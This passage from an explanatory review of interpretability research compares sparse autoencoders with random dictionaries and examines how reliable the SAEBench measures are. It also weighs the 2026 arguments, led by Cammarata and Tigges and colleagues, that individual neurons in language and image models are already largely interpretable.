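| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparison on the description test, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A researcher who saw only the 0.87 would probably conclude that the dictionary had found meaningful concepts.

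The comparison is weaker evidence against the trained SAE than the headline figures suggest. Those figures come from the best restricted version for each test, and no single version matches the trained SAE on all of them. Every restricted version also still has some trained parts. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance every time, and did significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

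The soft-frozen atoms can move further than their name implies. An atom that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point. That is a substantial change in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting point, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but single-latent probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68.

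More specific tests can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. Makelov and colleagues had GPT-2 Small complete sentences about Mary and John. SAEs trained on the task's sentences gave much better control over the model than SAEs with frozen random atoms.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

If random dictionaries can score well, rankings of trained ones also need checking. SAEBench's measures often give conflicting results. Increasing the number of latents improved reconstruction and descriptions for every type of SAE, but usually made absorption worse. It also tended to lower scores on spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biased examples, such as a set where all the doctors are men, then remove the latents associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

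Chanin audited six of the measures in 2026 and recommended abandoning two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The second checks whether removing the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class without affecting the classifiers for other classes. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs received more training.

The audit also used artificial data with 16,384 known directions, many arranged in hierarchies. Chanin built an ideal dictionary with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly correct codes. This dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal at its standard setting. Scores on targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how closely the atoms matched the true directions.

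Other measures were more reliable but could still be too noisy for small comparisons. Chanin repeated each test five times on one SAE and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to count as reliable:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation between repeats

This was 0.008 for probing with five latents on 113 datasets, where the average score was 0.80. It was 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed, where the average score was 0.094. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed in a single setting, only 7 of 34 scores separated them by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

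Probing on the 113 datasets was the most reliable measure apart from reconstruction, but probing scores can be near their maximum even when an SAE's atoms don't closely match the true directions. On the artificial data, a classifier that could use 16 latents identified single concepts with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' atoms and the true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

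The audit did not cover absorption, so it provides no evidence for or against the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage there. It also couldn't compare description scores or the editing test with known directions, because artificial vectors have no text to describe and no language model to edit. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen dictionaries came closest to fully trained ones on those two tests.

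## The renewed case for single neurons

Neurons have one clear advantage over learned atoms. They are already part of the network, so they don't have to be learned and don't change with the random seed or the size of a dictionary. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The best-known was Nick Cammarata, who had helped build the original case against them and now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial stake in the argument, which makes checks by outsiders especially useful.

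### Cammarata's argument

Cammarata presents *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition in the image network Inception v1.
2. That network's late layers looked incoherent because of faults in its architecture, which weak tools made worse.
3. A neuron that responds to several things has usually spread from one concept to related ones.
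4. Researchers can therefore study neurons and their connections directly, without first learning a dictionary.

One neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

The other is a circuit (a group of connected neurons) that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector appeared to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The two researchers took this to mean the network was storing "car" in an unrelated combination of neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

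For the second step, Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with architectural changes originally designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them largely interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

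This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original network's neurons hard to interpret, because both networks had the same number. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts, whereas we would expect them to combine more unrelated concepts if small networks used superposition to save space. But these results cover only one family of image networks and depend on a person's judgment of what is easy to interpret.

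Cammarata calls the third step "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, although each extension followed naturally from the one before. When Cammarata retrained the original Inception v1 and followed its least legible neurons, they also expanded to neighboring concepts.

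Even if Cammarata is right about both classic examples, other evidence of superposition remains. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues found sets of polysemantic neurons that together detect terms such as "social security".

### Counting the jobs of a neuron

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

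A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models have two sets of reading weights, called the gate and the up projection, and multiply the two readings:

activation = SiLU(gate reading) × up reading

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It maps a gate reading of 3 to about 2.86, so an up reading of 2 produces an activation of about 5.7, and one of −2 produces about −5.7. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the activation's sign determines whether the stream moves along this vector or in the opposite direction.

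Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons. A neuron with large positive values for dogs and large negative values for tax law would count as two poles with one concept each, and we could still tell the concepts apart by their sign. But small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* often learned this same arrangement, with two concepts sharing one dimension in opposite directions. A high share of single-concept poles therefore doesn't rule out every kind of superposition.

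The percentages also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. In a closer look at smaller samples, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Imperfect tools can make a neuron's behavior look less coherent than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because it often became active just before the word "boat", and the tool used only the preceding text. Cammarata regards the 90% as a rough indication and included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

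These choices make the 90% hard to compare with the 2023 results from Bricken and colleagues, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Their rater saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, and their model had only one layer. Better tools, larger models and more lenient counting could each explain part of the difference.

### What neurons do in a computation

A neuron can have a clear meaning without mattering to the output, so some researchers have studied neurons' effects instead. In a study published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues found small sets of MLP neurons that kept Llama 3.1 8B choosing correctly between "is" and "are". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) credits Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful, where "faithful" means that a circuit reproduces the full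 model's behavior on the task.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed Cammarata's essay with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote. They reasoned that neurons would be useless for interpretability if too many mattered at once, if each had too many roles, or if no description could predict their activity. They tested for all three problems in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

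This model is a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Another expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

In the first test, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts for each token, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Different neurons are strongly active on different tokens, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

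For the second test, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons its output affects, then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

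Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Passages written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In a harder version of this test, the model had to simulate a neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the real neuron, inserted the simulated values where its activation was high, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this reversed. The simulations achieved 73% of the reduction that a perfect simulation would have achieved in the same range. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation in this range would lower it by 0.008, a 73% score would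 mean lowering it by about 0.006.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results. A description such as "dogs" can easily distinguish the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text, even if the neuron responds to all pets. The simulation is better evidence because errors on individual tokens lower its score, but it too covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, since neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

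They also used random directions as a baseline in their analysis of circuits. Such baselines are important because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT as often as for single coordinates. But the 95% figure measures how well descriptions separate a neuron's passages from random text, so we can't tell from it whether a random direction would do worse.

### A test on 23 models

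All the sparsity results in Tigges and colleagues' paper came from one model. A group writing as inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They let each model's loss rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep per token.

The share of neurons needed fell as model size increased in all four families of dense models (models without separate experts). In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9).

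| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore mean considering 286,000 active neurons, even if each one had a perfect description. Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a stricter limit in absolute terms.

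Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% also excludes the shared expert, from which they removed no activations. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit.

The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly French text to one expert, for example, that expert's neurons will respond mostly to French text because they rarely receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

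The study tests only sparsity, so its title is broader than its results support. It doesn't measure how many neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

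One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. These inputs have little in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic if we study only its inputs. But its role in the output is simple, because in both cases it promotes the token "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate it didn't mention the name.

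Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Facts were spread across many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

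A polysemantic neuron can still pass this test if it adds one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, but never both at once. The 1% is therefore not the share of polysemantic neurons. The result is about whether we can understand a neuron's contribution to a particular output, which helps explain that output but doesn't give the neuron a single meaning in every context.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and output vectors, without training a dictionary or a probe. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about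 as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received further training.

SAEs also did worse than labelled methods at detecting concepts in AxBench, so labelled methods keep their advantage whether the unlabelled method uses atoms or neurons. Using neurons does avoid the need to train an SAE.

### Meaning, computation and the size of a concept

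Researchers on both sides sometimes use "clean" or "interpretable" for claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it concerns | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Meaning | Ratings across the full range of activations |
| The strongest 7.8% of expert activations nearly preserve the loss | Computation | Removing other activations, in more models |
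| Most neurons have one dominant mode | Computation, followed by naming | Comparing the modes of neurons and random directions |
| Neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once | Meaning of the output | Ratings of outputs by people who don't know the hypothesis |
| "iy" and "do it yourself" belong to one neuron's concept | What counts as one concept | No experiment can decide this alone |

The cat-and-car neuron shows why the last row matters. If the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, we can count one concept instead of two. But a researcher still can't tell from this neuron whether a photograph shows a cat, because a car can activate it too.

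Cammarata agrees that exactly where one concept ends matters little, but argues that why things share a neuron matters much more. Under superposition, a neuron might combine any concepts that rarely interfere, so its known concepts would be a poor guide to the rest. If neurons instead spread to related concepts, a neuron's known concepts should help us guess the others. Researchers could test this claim about how networks learn by following neurons during training.

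Several researchers doubted that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

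Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a list of what individual neurons respond to doesn't explain how they work together. Cammarata has also said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Shafran and colleagues' factorization suggests that combinations matter in at least some cases, since the seven weekday concepts shared a core group of neurons.

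Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, as Nanda and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress with experiments. A researcher with these priorities has less reason to care whether neurons or learned atoms are the network's own units.

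Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most valuable when they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The writer suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads. A description based on ordinary text could easily miss a mode that appears only in such inputs. The writer also asks whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than the prompt alone does.

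### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons?

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If this is correct, both sides are partly right. The claim applies to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

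Linsefors gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. The network could correct the resulting errors, but this would probably cost more than it gained.
4. VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons.

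The second reason fits the earlier example, in which 36,864 MLP neurons write to a stream with 768 dimensions. It also fits Adler and Shavit's proof that a network needs many more neurons to compute new results than dimensions to store them.

The fourth reason is weaker because the number of components that VPD finds may depend on the method as well as the network. Similarly, the number of atoms in a dictionary isn't a count of concepts.

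If Linsefors is right, many of the results that seem to conflict are about different parts of the network. The SAEs for GPT-4, and many of those in Gemma Scope, were trained on the residual stream. Its axes are mostly arbitrary, so clean MLP neurons wouldn't make these SAEs unnecessary. But the case for SAEs trained on MLP activations would be much weaker. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly expects separate tools for the residual stream and for attention, and expects MLPs to be "fairly sparse and tractable already".

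But the proposal doesn't settle the dispute about the neurons themselves. The polysemantic neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are MLP neurons. They may be a special case, because the word pairs they detect never occur at the same token. If so, Linsefors's first reason would not apply to them, and networks could share neurons between concepts that never occur together while giving other concepts separate neurons.

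*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic. It also describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect set of units. Units in different layers are connected through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection between two of them is the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. When many directions share a small space, unrelated units end up connected.

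Suppose three neurons write "red", "green" and "blue" to a two-dimensional stream along directions 120 degrees apart, and a later neuron reads "red" along (1, 0). The later neuron has nothing to do with green, but its connection to the green neuron has a strength of −0.5. This connection may do no harm if red and green never occur together, but a researcher who looked only at the weights would think that green suppresses the later neuron for a reason. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and trained a one-layer transformer to study them. Clean neurons would not remove these connections, so researchers would still need to use real inputs to check which ones the network depends on.
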